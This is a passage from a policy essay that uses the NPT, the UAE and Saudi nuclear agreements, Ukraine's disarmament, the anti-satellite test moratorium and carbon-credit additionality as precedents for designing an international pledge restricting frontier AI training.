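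A more serious difference is that a state could break an AI pledge much faster than it could build a nuclear weapon. Iraq worked for about a decade after the Israeli strike without finishing a bomb, Libya made no real progress in two decades, and North Korea tested a bomb 20 years after starting its reactor. Those delays left time for slow inspections and even slower diplomacy. A state that had to build a data centre first might need a year or two, which is still enough time for others to react. One that already hosted a large data centre could begin a training run within weeks of deciding to, if it had the engineers. In the six months between two inspections, a thousand H100s could complete 15 training runs at the limit in MIRI's draft, so an AI treaty could not rely on the inspection schedule that Iraq had.

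Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian uses that make forbidden work harder to identify. Iraq bought reactors that the NPT entitled it to have, and North Korea described its reprocessing plant as a radiochemical laboratory. Still, an ordinary nuclear power station cannot explode like a bomb, and its fuel needs further enrichment or reprocessing before it can be used in a weapon. Inspectors can watch for that extra step. In AI, the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model, and the same model may be good at both research assistance and hacking. Hatz describes a proposal by Hickey to make permitted and forbidden systems easier to tell apart, which might be possible for some hardware but looks very hard for general-purpose models.

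The main dispute is over how many breaches the world can tolerate. North Korea's bomb is dangerous, but it did not give its neighbours a bomb. Anyone who steals or downloads a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the finished product. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues see no direct nuclear parallel. The nearest may be the electronic files on bomb design that worried the IAEA during its Libyan investigation. Libya had such documents and still could not build a bomb, whereas someone with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, usually far fewer than it took to train.

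A treaty that failed once in half a century would not be good enough for MIRI, which wants to prevent human extinction. But someone who expects frontier AI to do serious but limited harm, as new weapons usually have, could reasonably be pleased with an AI treaty that did as well as the NPT.

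## What non-nuclear states received for their promises

The NPT offered every member that renounced nuclear weapons the same promises in return, whether it was Kenya or West Germany. The value of those promises depended on what a member could do with them. A few states also negotiated separately and got terms that the treaty does not provide.

### Benefits open to every member

Article IV recognises the "inalienable right" of all members to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they keep their promise not to build weapons. Members also undertake to help each other with equipment, materials and information, with due regard for the needs of developing countries. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), specifies no sum of money and does not oblige any supplier to sell a particular reactor. The right to trade was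 valuable to Japan, which was building a large nuclear industry, but less so to Kenya, which still has no nuclear power station.

Article V even offered members cheap nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals. No member ever collected.

The closest thing to a payment is the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and expert advice in about 150 countries and territories. In the early 2020s its main fund, which depends on voluntary contributions, had a target of roughly €90 million a year. That is about €600,000 per country, less than the price of many modern radiotherapy machines. Much of the work concerns health, farming and water. In the 1990s, for example, the agency helped Zanzibar eliminate the tsetse fly from its main island by releasing males sterilised with radiation.

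A country qualifies for this help by joining the agency, even if, like Pakistan, it has not joined the NPT. The programme is therefore a weak reward for renouncing the bomb, although it may make small members feel that the system benefits them.

Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race. The duty falls mainly on the five recognised nuclear powers, and it has no deadline. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but mostly because the Cold War ended. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Disarmament would also benefit outsiders as much as members, so a state did not need to sign to share the benefit.

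The nuclear powers offered protection against nuclear attack separately from the treaty, which contains none. In 1968, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union said they would seek immediate action by the Security Council if anyone attacked a non-nuclear member with nuclear weapons or threatened to. All three can veto Council action, so the assurance was of little use against any of them. In 1995, all five nuclear powers declared that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members. China attached no conditions, while the other four made an exception for any state that joined a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies.

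The security assurances given to non-nuclear states are political declarations rather than treaty obligations. They matter most to states with a nuclear-armed enemy, but such states generally wanted more. West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which could all plausibly have built a bomb, also had alliances in which the United States undertook to defend them, while Kenya received only the declarations.

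### Whether the reward builds the capability

Nuclear assistance can bring a state closer to the weapon it has renounced. India was outside the NPT, but it had promised Canada that it would use a Canadian-supplied research reactor only for peaceful purposes. It made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, looked for a similar effect in the IAEA's technical cooperation, which earlier studies of nuclear assistance had ignored. They sorted the agency's projects since 1972 by subject and found that assistance with the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel, was associated with states' decisions to pursue nuclear weapons. They think such help makes a weapons programme cheaper and therefore more attractive.

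The causation could also run the other way, since a government that secretly wants a bomb has an obvious reason to ask the IAEA for training in handling uranium. That would be little comfort, because the states asking for the most sensitive help would be those whose promises were least reliable. As in the studies of the NPT itself, a handful of cases could also produce the result.

Hymans (2011) challenges the claim that civil nuclear cooperation helps developing countries build a bomb. Hymans argues that cooperation can hamper a weapons effort by giving scientists more independence from their government and foreign contacts that make it easier to leave. The main case is Yugoslavia under Tito, which received substantial foreign help and never built a weapon. One case is not enough to establish how often this happens, and a richer government might be able to keep its scientists.

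The political scientist Nicholas Miller gives a broader reply in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He accepts that a nuclear energy programme gives a state more technical capacity, but argues that it also attracts scrutiny and makes sanctions more painful, because the state now depends on foreign fuel and parts. Much of this restraint exists because governments worried about proliferation and acted on that worry, so Miller calls the fear at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy". On this account, civil nuclear power carries a fairly low risk of proliferation as long as suppliers keep worrying about it.

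Miller is writing about power programmes and Brown and Kaplow about fuel-cycle projects, so both may be right. The important difference is whether the supplier can withdraw the benefit. A state that buys reactor fuel loses out every year the supplier refuses to sell, as Italy and Japan realised in 1974, but a state whose engineers have learned to process uranium keeps that knowledge after the cooperation ends. Similarly, an AI supplier can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back what engineers have learned about training one.

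### The Emirati agreement

The United Arab Emirates is a much clearer example of an exchange than the NPT. In March 2008, before it had any nuclear power stations, it announced that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at home. It had no facilities for doing either. In May 2009, it signed an agreement with the United States that made the policy legally binding.

The 30-year agreement reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) allows American companies to sell the Emirates reactors, components and low-enriched fuel. The United States "shall endeavor" to ensure a reliable fuel supply but does not guarantee one. The agreement does not provide any enrichment or reprocessing technology.

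The Emirates also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before American nuclear exports could begin. This voluntary addition to a state's safeguards agreement gives IAEA inspectors more information and access to more places, including undeclared ones. The IAEA finalised the model text in 1997, after Iraq and North Korea had shown how much ordinary inspections could miss. In exceptional circumstances, the United States could require the Emirates to send sensitive nuclear material out of the country.

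The Emirates received no cash for renouncing enrichment. Most of what it received was permission to buy nuclear technology, on terms that other American partners had obtained without giving up enrichment. Obama's message calls the renunciation the first of its kind in an American agreement. It probably earned the Emirates trust, which mattered because the country was asking Congress for nuclear technology while Iran was enriching uranium across the Gulf.

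The permission was still valuable. In December 2009, the Emirates ordered four reactors from a South Korean consortium for about $20 billion. The design included American technology, so the project needed American export licences. All four reactors were operating by 2024 and supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

The reactors have also given the Emirates more to lose by breaking the promise. If the country began to enrich uranium, the United States could end cooperation and demand the return of what it had supplied. The promise required almost no sacrifice in 2009, when the nuclear programme existed only on paper. It is now a real constraint because breaking it could disrupt spare parts, fuel and technical support for a large share of the national power supply.

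By going first, the Emirates risked a neighbour later getting a better deal. The United States therefore confirmed that the terms would be "no less favorable" than those it gave any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East. Obama's message traces the idea to the 1981 American agreement with Egypt. If a neighbour does get more, the Emirates can ask to renegotiate.

The clause made it easier to sign early, since the Emirates would not be left with worse terms than a neighbour that held out longer. It also gave Washington a reason to be firm with everyone else, because it might have to offer the Emirates any concession it made to another country. But it made the Emirati promise depend on a negotiation in which the Emirates would take no part.

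### How far the precedent spread

The Emirati government was promoting the deal as a "gold standard" on the day it was signed, according to the UAE Embassy's *President Obama advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement* (2009). Obama told Congress that it could become a model for the region.

Few other countries accepted a binding ban on enrichment and reprocessing. Taiwan, which depends heavily on American protection, did so in a 2013 agreement. Vietnam's 2014 agreement expressed only an intention to rely on the international fuel market. South Korea wanted to keep the option of enrichment, and its agreement created a procedure through which Seoul and Washington could approve enrichment to less than 20 per cent. In November 2025, Donald Trump dropped the long-standing American opposition to South Korea's use of that procedure, and the two governments are now negotiating the scope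 of an enrichment programme, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that favours strict conditions.

Countries that had no plans to enrich, or that could not risk offending Washington, accepted the ban on enrichment. South Korea, with a large nuclear industry and a nuclear-armed neighbour, did not accept it. This pattern resembles the order in which states joined the NPT.

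### Saudi Arabia's refusal

Saudi Arabia joined the NPT in 1988 and has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. Like the Emirates in 2009, it has no enrichment plant or nuclear power stations. It is seeking bids for its first two large reactors. In 2023, its energy minister said the kingdom wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including fuel for export, although the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency have described uranium deposits there as "severely uneconomic" to mine.

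Saudi Arabia's nuclear talks with the United States stalled for more than a decade because it would neither renounce enrichment nor accept an Additional Protocol. During that time, its crown prince repeatedly said the country would match any Iranian bomb. The Trump administration eventually dropped both conditions. The two energy ministers signed an agreement in July 2026, and the administration sent it to Congress on 24 August.

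| | Emirates, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Renounced at home for the life of the agreement | Possible after a two-year joint study, if both governments agree in writing; up to 5 per cent at first, and up to 20 per cent after a second study |
| American enrichment technology | Excluded | Transfer possible, but not of centrifuge designs |
| Inspections | Additional Protocol required before American exports | Extra IAEA checks only at sites of joint work; no Additional Protocol required |
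| Length | 30 years | 30 years |

Enriching uranium to the 20 per cent ceiling takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so the ceiling is less reassuring than it sounds. One option is a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run on Saudi soil, so that Saudi staff never handled the technology. The Arms Control Association objects that knowledge could leak and that Saudi Arabia could seize the plant in a crisis. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the joint study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. The administration has classified two side letters that may settle such details.

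On 23 July, Trump wrote that "there will be no enrichment of material", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*, although the agreement's text allows for it. The same day, he made the deal conditional on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition. White House officials still insist on it, and Saudi officials have avoided contradicting them, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington.

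Congress can block the agreement only by passing a resolution against it, which the president can veto. On 1 December, two Democratic senators said they expected a vote within days, but the resolution seemed unlikely to pass, as Zengerle (2026) reported in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*. AGSI expects the agreement to take effect later in December but thinks the Democratic majorities elected in November could make it hard to carry out.

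Neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium when it signed, yet Saudi Arabia, which refused to renounce enrichment, seems to have got better terms. Governments considering an early restraint pledge could conclude that they should wait and make threats. The Saudi threat probably did improve the Saudi terms, since it gave Washington a reason to want Americans inside the Saudi programme. But Saudi Arabia also had more to offer than the Emirates, including a large market for American companies, and some supporters of the deal feared that Russia or China would step in if Washington refused. The Arms Control Association doubts that they would, partly because Russia prefers to sell customers fuel for the life of a reactor.

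Refusing to make such a promise also had drawbacks. The Emirates has four working reactors, while Saudi Arabia has spent much of the same period negotiating. The Saudis now have a procedure that might lead to American enrichment technology, but they still have no right to it.

The concession may also hurt the United States more than it helps Saudi Arabia. The Emirates could use its clause to ask for the same terms, which might end the only renunciation of this kind in the Gulf. Trump has suggested that he wants Iran to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years, and the Arms Control Association expects Iran to resist if its rival Saudi Arabia could host an enrichment plant much sooner. But the administration told Congress that the deal "contains strong nonproliferation terms", and a jointly run plant would at least be easier to monitor than one that Saudi Arabia built alone. That argument is reasonable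 if Saudi Arabia was going to enrich anyway, but it has no enrichment plant and poor uranium deposits, so it was not obviously about to start.

### Ukraine had something to hand over

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not readily launch the weapons. But Ukraine had physical custody, a missile industry and capable engineers, and it might have gained full control in time.

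Ukraine asked for security commitments and for compensation for the uranium in the warheads. In a joint statement of 14 January 1994, the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that within ten months Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia and receive in exchange reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States would advance Russia $60 million to help pay for the exchange. It also promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling weapons, and later provided considerably more.

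Ukraine received its security terms in the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, when it joined the NPT. The United States, Britain and Russia agreed to respect Ukraine's borders, to refrain from using force against it, and to seek Security Council action if it faced nuclear aggression, but they did not promise to defend it. The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

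John Mearsheimer, an American scholar of international relations, argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. The invasion makes his argument look prescient, but keeping the weapons was a worse option than it appears in hindsight. Ukraine would have had to take control of the warheads against Russian and American opposition and maintain them without the Soviet weapons laboratories, during an economic collapse in which it badly needed foreign help.

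In the material part of this deal, Ukraine could count fuel deliveries and Russia could count warheads, so each could stop if the other did. The United Arab Emirates had nothing comparable to hand over, so the United States could reward it only for continuing not to enrich uranium, through trade that would also continue for decades.

For a state worried about being cheated, the Emirati arrangement is better than Ukraine's in one respect, because the Emirates kept some leverage. Ukraine gave up its leverage within about two years in exchange for assurances that had to last indefinitely. When Russia broke them, Ukraine could not take the warheads back. The United States knows that if it stopped honouring its side of the 2009 agreement, the Emirates could reconsider enrichment.

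## The moratorium on destructive anti-satellite tests

On 18 April 2022, at a military base in California, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing", and called on other states to make the same commitment. The United States received nothing in return for its pledge, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that no country had made one like it before. The United States had already shot down two satellites, so it was giving up something it could do, whereas most of the countries that later made the same pledge had never had such a weapon.

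### The weapon and its debris

A direct-ascent anti-satellite weapon is a missile launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to hit a satellite. The United States, Russia, China and India have each tested one by destroying a satellite of their own.

The collision leaves fragments that circle the Earth fast enough to wreck whatever they hit, and nobody can clear them up. China's test of January 2007 created more than 3,500 pieces large enough to track. Over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to *Focus Issue* (2025) from the Secure World Foundation, an American non-profit that works on space security. Russia's test of November 2021 created more than 1,800 pieces and forced seven people aboard the International Space Station to shelter in their capsules. Russia's target was in a lower orbit, where traces of air slow fragments until they fall, and only about 300 pieces were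 left by February 2023, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Three More Countries Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests* (2023). Of the 6,904 pieces catalogued from all the tests by the four countries, 2,773 remain in orbit, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026).

Debris from a destructive test threatens every country's satellites, including those of the country that ran the test. American forces depend heavily on satellites, so the United States has a strong interest in stopping these tests, whoever conducts them.

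### The scope of the promise

The American promise covers only destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. The United States can still develop and stockpile the missiles, and the Secure World Foundation points out that it could use them in a war. It can also test them as long as it destroys nothing in orbit, for instance by aiming at an empty point in space. The promise doesn't cover lasers, jamming, cyberattacks or weapons that attack from orbit.

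The United States also continues to test missile defences, which use almost the same technology as anti-satellite weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that a missile able to carry its payload 2,000 kilometres can typically lift it about 1,000 kilometres high. Satellites follow predictable paths, so they can be easier to hit than incoming warheads. The United States can therefore maintain most of the relevant skills without breaking its promise.

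The test ban is probably a greater sacrifice for a country that has never tested. The United States knows from its tests in 1985 and 2008 that it can hit a satellite, whereas Japan would have to trust a weapon it had never tested against one. The NPT produced a similar imbalance when it let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. Indian strategists argued for years that their country should test an anti-satellite missile before a new treaty could shut it out in the same way, and India did so in 2019.

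The American promise has no legal force. Any administration could drop it, according to *Golden Dome*, an October 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. In 1985 Congress went further and barred tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow refrained from them, but the next year Ronald Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. Two congressional resolutions supporting the 2022 promise lapsed without a vote.

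The promise is unusually easy to verify. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reports that the State Department called it "verifiable and attributable by many parties". Unlike an AI training run, a destructive test creates a sudden cloud of debris that several countries and companies can track and trace to a launch. A country that broke its word would be caught within hours, without inspectors.

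### Who joined

Canada made the same pledge in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022) reported that Switzerland, Australia and France had joined by early December. The Netherlands followed in February 2023, and most of the countries that joined later were also members of the European Union.

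Thirty-eight states, including the United States, had made the pledge by 5 November 2024, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023, since updated). The total has hardly changed since then; the Lowy Institute still put it at about three dozen in October 2026.

The foundation's 2026 report reviews 13 countries that are developing ways to attack or disrupt satellites. This list is broader than a list of states that might build a direct-ascent missile, because it also covers jamming and cyberattacks, but it can be used to sort the members roughly.

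| | Made the pledge | Have not made it |
|---|---|---|
| Have destroyed a satellite with a missile | United States | Russia, China, India |
| Have not, but are developing some means of attacking or disrupting satellites | Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea | Iran, Israel, North Korea |
| Everyone else | 31 states, including Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland and the Netherlands | Most of the world |

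A few of the 31, such as Canada and the Netherlands, could perhaps build the weapon with enough time and money, but most have no prospect of doing so. The six in the middle row are interesting because they resemble the future entrants of an AI treaty. All six are American allies, and none was known to be planning a destructive test. France and Germany have since shown interest in lasers that could disable a satellite without breaking it up. The pledge may have steered them towards lasers, but they had good reason to avoid debris anyway.

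### The vote at the United Nations

On 7 December 2022, the UN General Assembly adopted an American-sponsored resolution by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. The votes against included Russia, China and Iran, and the abstentions included India and Pakistan, according to the Assembly's published roll call. The resolution, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), "calls upon all States to commit" not to conduct such tests. It describes this commitment as an "urgent, initial measure" and mentions legally binding agreements only as something later steps might contribute to.

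A state that voted yes was therefore asking every state, including itself, to make the pledge. About 117 of the 155 that voted yes have not done so. SpaceNews (2023) reported that six months after the vote, supporters were still trying to turn votes into pledges. Some of these governments have no space programme and may see no point in promising anything. Others may not want to join an American initiative that Russia and China oppose. If so, pledging does a little diplomatic harm even to a state with no missiles, which makes the pledge slightly more than empty talk. But that harm reflects the state's relations with the great powers and has little to do with its intentions in space.

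Russia and China reject the pledge as insufficient and want a treaty that would ban weapons in orbit. Such a treaty would obstruct Golden Dome, the American plan for missile interceptors in space, but would not restrict their own ground-launched missiles. India has also long said it prefers a binding treaty. The Lowy Institute commentary argues that both camps propose binding rules only when compliance would require them to give up little. The evidence fits that judgement, which means that a capable state can promise to give up almost nothing as easily as an incapable one can.

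### Whether the pledges changed anything

No country is publicly known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since Russia did so in November 2021. CSIS's *2025 Space Threat Assessment* (2025) found no known tests or uses of anti-satellite missiles since its previous edition. Russia has refrained even while fighting in Ukraine, whose forces rely on Western satellites.

This record is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that the moratorium works, because destructive tests were already rare. In the 15 years before the American pledge, four countries destroyed one satellite each, in 2007, 2008, 2019 and 2021. If tests occurred at random at that rate, we would expect about 1.2 of them between April 2022 and December 2026, and the chance of seeing none would be about 29 per cent. Eleven years passed between the American test of 2008 and the Indian test of 2019, with no pledge in place.

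Supporters have also given a good reason why countries might stop testing even without the pledge. The Secure World Foundation and the Federation of American Scientists both argue that destructive tests have little military value. The foundation notes that everyone can see who fired the missile, that the debris endangers the attacker's own satellites, and that destroying one satellite achieves little against a network of hundreds. These are sound arguments for signing, but the more convincing they are, the less we can credit the pledge for the absence of tests.

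Russia, China and India, the countries that most needed persuading, have all stayed out of the pledge for more than four and a half years. Diplomatic isolation does not seem to trouble Russia much. In April 2024, it vetoed a Security Council resolution against an arms race in space. More than 60 countries had sponsored the resolution and 13 of the Council's 15 members supported it, while China abstained (UN Geneva, *General Assembly debates Russia’s veto of space arms race resolution*, 2024).

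The competition has moved to weapons that the pledge does not cover. In September 2026, the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the United States had weapons in orbit, which no American official had acknowledged before. The Secure World Foundation thinks they are probably jammers or similar devices, because American policy is to avoid creating debris (*US has on-orbit space control weapons*). In October, China reportedly fired a weapon from a satellite at a missile launched from Earth. Two people told Reuters that the test left no dangerous debris (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*).

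A supporter could reasonably count the lack of debris as a success, since debris was the problem the pledge was meant to prevent. But China never made the pledge, and may have avoided creating debris only to protect its own satellites. Someone who hoped the moratorium would be a first step towards arms control in space has much less evidence of success.

Meink gave an unusually direct account of why American restraint weakened. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) reports that Meink told a defence conference on 5 December that the United States and its allies had "really restricted our development of space weapons" to discourage others, but that China had kept testing until it became irresponsible not to respond. An official who wants money for new weapons has an obvious motive to say this. But if the account is even partly true, a capable state tried to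 lead by example across a whole class of weapons and gave up when its main rival did not follow.

Progress towards a treaty has been slow. A UN working group on space threats, with more than 70 countries taking part, ended in 2023 without agreement. A successor began a four-year process in April 2025. The Federation of American Scientists reported that at its July 2026 session, some delegates called for a legally binding ban on destructive tests and others objected that a test ban was too narrow. The United States put forward seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space that month, none of which mentioned its own pledge.

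### What the small states added

The best argument for the 31 pledges in the bottom row of the table is that they could help build a taboo. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and examined ten arms control treaties. Bennett concluded that small states' support is essential when an agreement relies on a taboo against a type of weapon, because a taboo needs as many states as possible behind it. Bennett also found that negotiators keep referring back to General Assembly votes, especially at difficult moments, even though the votes are not binding.

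On this view, New Zealand's pledge will matter if a country tests again, because that country will find it harder to call the test normal when dozens of governments have pledged not to test. Nobody knows yet whether that would change the country's plans. The 155 votes for the resolution already provide much of the same support, so the pledges add something only if a government's promise carries more weight than its vote. It probably carries a little more, since the government has at least shown that it will accept the rule it recommends.

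The pledges may also reassure other members, as wide membership in the NPT may have done, but a pledge from Switzerland will not reassure an American planner who worries about Chinese missiles.

### Why it matters who goes first

Countries had discussed weapons in space at the UN since the early 1980s without much progress, and the idea of a test ban gained momentum only after the United States, which had run such tests, gave them up. Bennett finds that sponsorship by a large state is very important to most arms control treaties. Once the United States had acted, its allies could adopt the same policy at no risk to the alliance. They could also ask Russia to stop tests that their own protector had already stopped.

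However, a capable leader is not enough to bring in its rivals. In October 2004, Russia made a competing pledge not to be the first to place weapons in outer space. By October 2025, 37 countries had made that pledge, almost exactly as many as had joined the American one. The Secure World Foundation notes that the Soviet Union had put more than a dozen weapons in space decades earlier, and that Russia may have tested more since 2017. The United States and Russia each proposed a rule that suited them and did not sign the other's.

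A pledge started by states without the capability is in a weaker position than either of these. In 2022 the United States offered to stop doing something that Russia had reason to fear. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call on frontier AI could turn it into a promise not to train frontier models, but they could not make the United States a similar offer. They would also lack a powerful sponsor. An American negotiator could dismiss their promise as easily as a Chinese negotiator dismisses New Zealand's pledge on anti-satellite tests.

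States without the capability can still start the process if a capable state takes over later. Ireland began the campaign for the NPT without any prospect of a bomb, but there was no treaty until the United States and the Soviet Union wanted one. Bennett finds that most arms control treaties draw on years or decades of preparation, while their supporters wait for the politics to change. Non-frontier states could use that time to agree on definitions and ways of checking compliance, and could promise in advance to join if the United States or China goes first. The first frontier state to act would then have a coalition ready, whereas the United States had to assemble one from nothing in 2022.

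## Payments for forests and emissions that were not under threat

New Zealand was not paid to renounce anti-satellite tests, but in climate policy, governments and companies have spent about two decades paying countries to emit less or leave their forests standing. Much of that restraint would have happened anyway. This record is easier to study than the nuclear one because countries report their emissions every year and satellite images show where forest has been lost.

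### Additionality and the baseline

Additionality is the extent to which paid restraint would not have happened without the payment. To judge it, a buyer needs a baseline, which is an estimate of what the seller would have done unpaid. No one can observe a baseline directly, because it describes something that didn't happen.

Suppose a country clears 10,000 hectares of forest in a year, and a donor pays it $1,000 for every hectare below a baseline of 15,000. The donor pays $5 million. If the country would have cleared 15,000 hectares without the payment, the donor has saved 5,000 of them at $1,000 each. If it would have cleared 12,000, the donor has saved only 2,000, at $2,500 each. If it would have cleared 10,000 anyway, the donor has saved nothing. The satellite pictures and the payment are the same in all three cases.

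The seller obviously wants a high baseline. The buyer often does too, since it can then report a larger saving for the same money.

A wasted payment usually costs only money, but it does more damage when the buyer receives an offset, a credit that it can count against its own emissions. If a power company buys a credit for a tonne of carbon dioxide that nobody was going to emit, and then emits an extra tonne itself, the trade has made climate change slightly worse.

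### Surplus allowances in Russia and Ukraine

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, most industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Each received one allowance for every tonne within its limit and could sell any it did not need. The limits were mostly based on emissions in 1990, just before the Soviet economy collapsed. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 level, although its emissions were already 39 per cent lower when it signed. Ukraine's emissions in the mid-2000s were less than half its limit.

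*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015), a Stockholm Environment Institute study, estimates that countries ended the period with 13 billion spare allowances, including 5.7 billion in Russia and more than 2.5 billion in Ukraine. Most existed because the limits were weak, and many resulted only from factories closing in the 1990s.

Less than 4 per cent of the surplus was sold. Some governments were reluctant to buy from countries with such large surpluses, and the European Union's carbon market, the largest in the world, did not accept Kyoto allowances. It did accept credits from Joint Implementation, which let a country with a Kyoto limit host a project to cut emissions and sell the reductions abroad.

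Joint Implementation guarded against worthless projects by requiring the host country to cancel one allowance for every credit it issued. A country with 10,000 one-tonne allowances that expects to emit 12,000 tonnes must cut 2,000. If it sells 1,000 credits from a project that saves nothing, it has 9,000 allowances left and must cut 3,000 tonnes, so its extra cuts offset the buyer's extra emissions. But a country with the same allowances that expects to emit only 6,000 tonnes can sell those credits and still have 3,000 allowances to spare. It cuts nothing, so the buyer's extra 1,000 tonnes are added to global emissions.

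Kollmuss and colleagues drew a random sample of 60 from the 642 projects on record, chosen to represent the mix of host countries, project types and approval routes. They read the public documents for each project and judged whether its claim to have depended on the credits was plausible, checking, for example, whether the developers had sought credits before starting work and whether the project would have made money without them. The claims were implausible for 43 per cent of the projects. These tended to be large, so they accounted for 73 per cent of the credits. The claims behind another 12 per cent of the credits were questionable. About 95 per cent of the 872 million credits came from countries with a large expected surplus. The team concluded that the scheme may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

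The team admits that these grades are subjective and that other reviewers might have graded some projects more leniently. But its separate review of the six largest project types gave a similar result, and some of the claims are very hard to defend. The largest group consisted of 78 Ukrainian projects, which earned a quarter of all the credits. Most of them dug coal out of waste heaps that might otherwise have caught fire. Almost all of the projects registered in 2012, at least four years after they started, and together they implicitly claimed to have produced about 30 per cent of Ukraine's coal. Zhezherin said that issuing the late Russian and Ukrainian credits "was like printing money", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How carbon credit scheme resulted in even more greenhouse gas emissions*.

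The worthless credits also displaced some good ones. The price of a credit fell from more than €12 in 2010 to less than 10 cents in early 2013, partly because supply was so large. Yet Ukraine issued over five times as many credits in 2012 as in 2011. Low prices stop projects that need the money, while projects that were going ahead anyway can still sell their credits. Market participants told the team that some Ukrainian landfill-gas projects were no longer feasible after the crash.

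Russia's generous emissions limit may have been necessary for the protocol to take effect. After the United States declined to ratify it, the protocol needed Russia's ratification, and Russia might have refused a stricter limit. This argument can justify giving Russia spare allowances, but it does not justify letting companies elsewhere use them to emit more.

### Guyana's agreement with Norway

Forest still covers about 85 per cent of Guyana. In November 2009, Norway agreed to pay the country up to $250 million over about five years for keeping deforestation low and governing its forests better.

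The two governments explained the method in their *Joint Concept Note on REDD+ cooperation between Guyana and Norway* (2009). (REDD+ is the UN's name for paying developing countries to protect forests.) Estimates of how fast Guyana had been clearing its forest ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent a year. The governments took 0.3 per cent, averaged it with the 0.6 per cent they estimated for tropical countries that were losing forest, and got a baseline of 0.45 per cent. They assumed that clearing a hectare released 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide and priced each tonne at $5. In their worked example, Guyana cleared 0.3 per cent of 15 million hectares, which was 22,500 hectares less than the baseline, and would have earned up to $41.3 million for supposedly saving that forest.

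Better data soon showed that Guyana had cleared an average of only 0.022 per cent of its forest a year over the previous two decades, as Stabroek News' *Stricter deforestation limits set in revised Norway deal* (2011) reported. In that example, the formula would have paid Guyana $41 million even if it cleared forest at nearly 14 times its historical rate.

In 2011, the governments cut the baseline to about 0.275 per cent. Guyana's actual deforestation rate in the first year of the agreement was 0.056 per cent, and the value of that year's restraint depends almost entirely on the baseline. The payments below come from applying the 2009 formula to 15 million hectares.

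| Baseline (share of forest cleared per year) | Hectares counted as saved | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 per cent (2009 agreement) | 59,100 | $108 million |
| 0.275 per cent (2011 revision) | 32,850 | $60 million |
| 0.022 per cent (Guyana's 20-year average) | None | Nothing |

The revision also added a much stricter test. Norway would reduce the payment if clearing rose above 0.056 per cent and would pay nothing at 0.1 per cent. The difference between those rates amounts to 6,600 hectares of clearing. With about $50 million a year at stake, each extra hectare in that range would have cost Guyana about $7,600 on average, four times what the basic formula implies. An inflated baseline made the payments large, but the stricter test could still have given Guyana a strong reason not to clear more.

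Norway enforced the test loosely. Guyana exceeded 0.056 per cent in several years, but Norway still paid the whole remaining balance in 2019, according to *The politics and performativity of REDD+ reference levels* (2022). Norway had paid about $150 million by the end of 2016, according to the Norwegian Ministry of the Environment's *Guyana*. More than half of that was for a hydroelectric dam project at Amaila Falls that the government later dropped.

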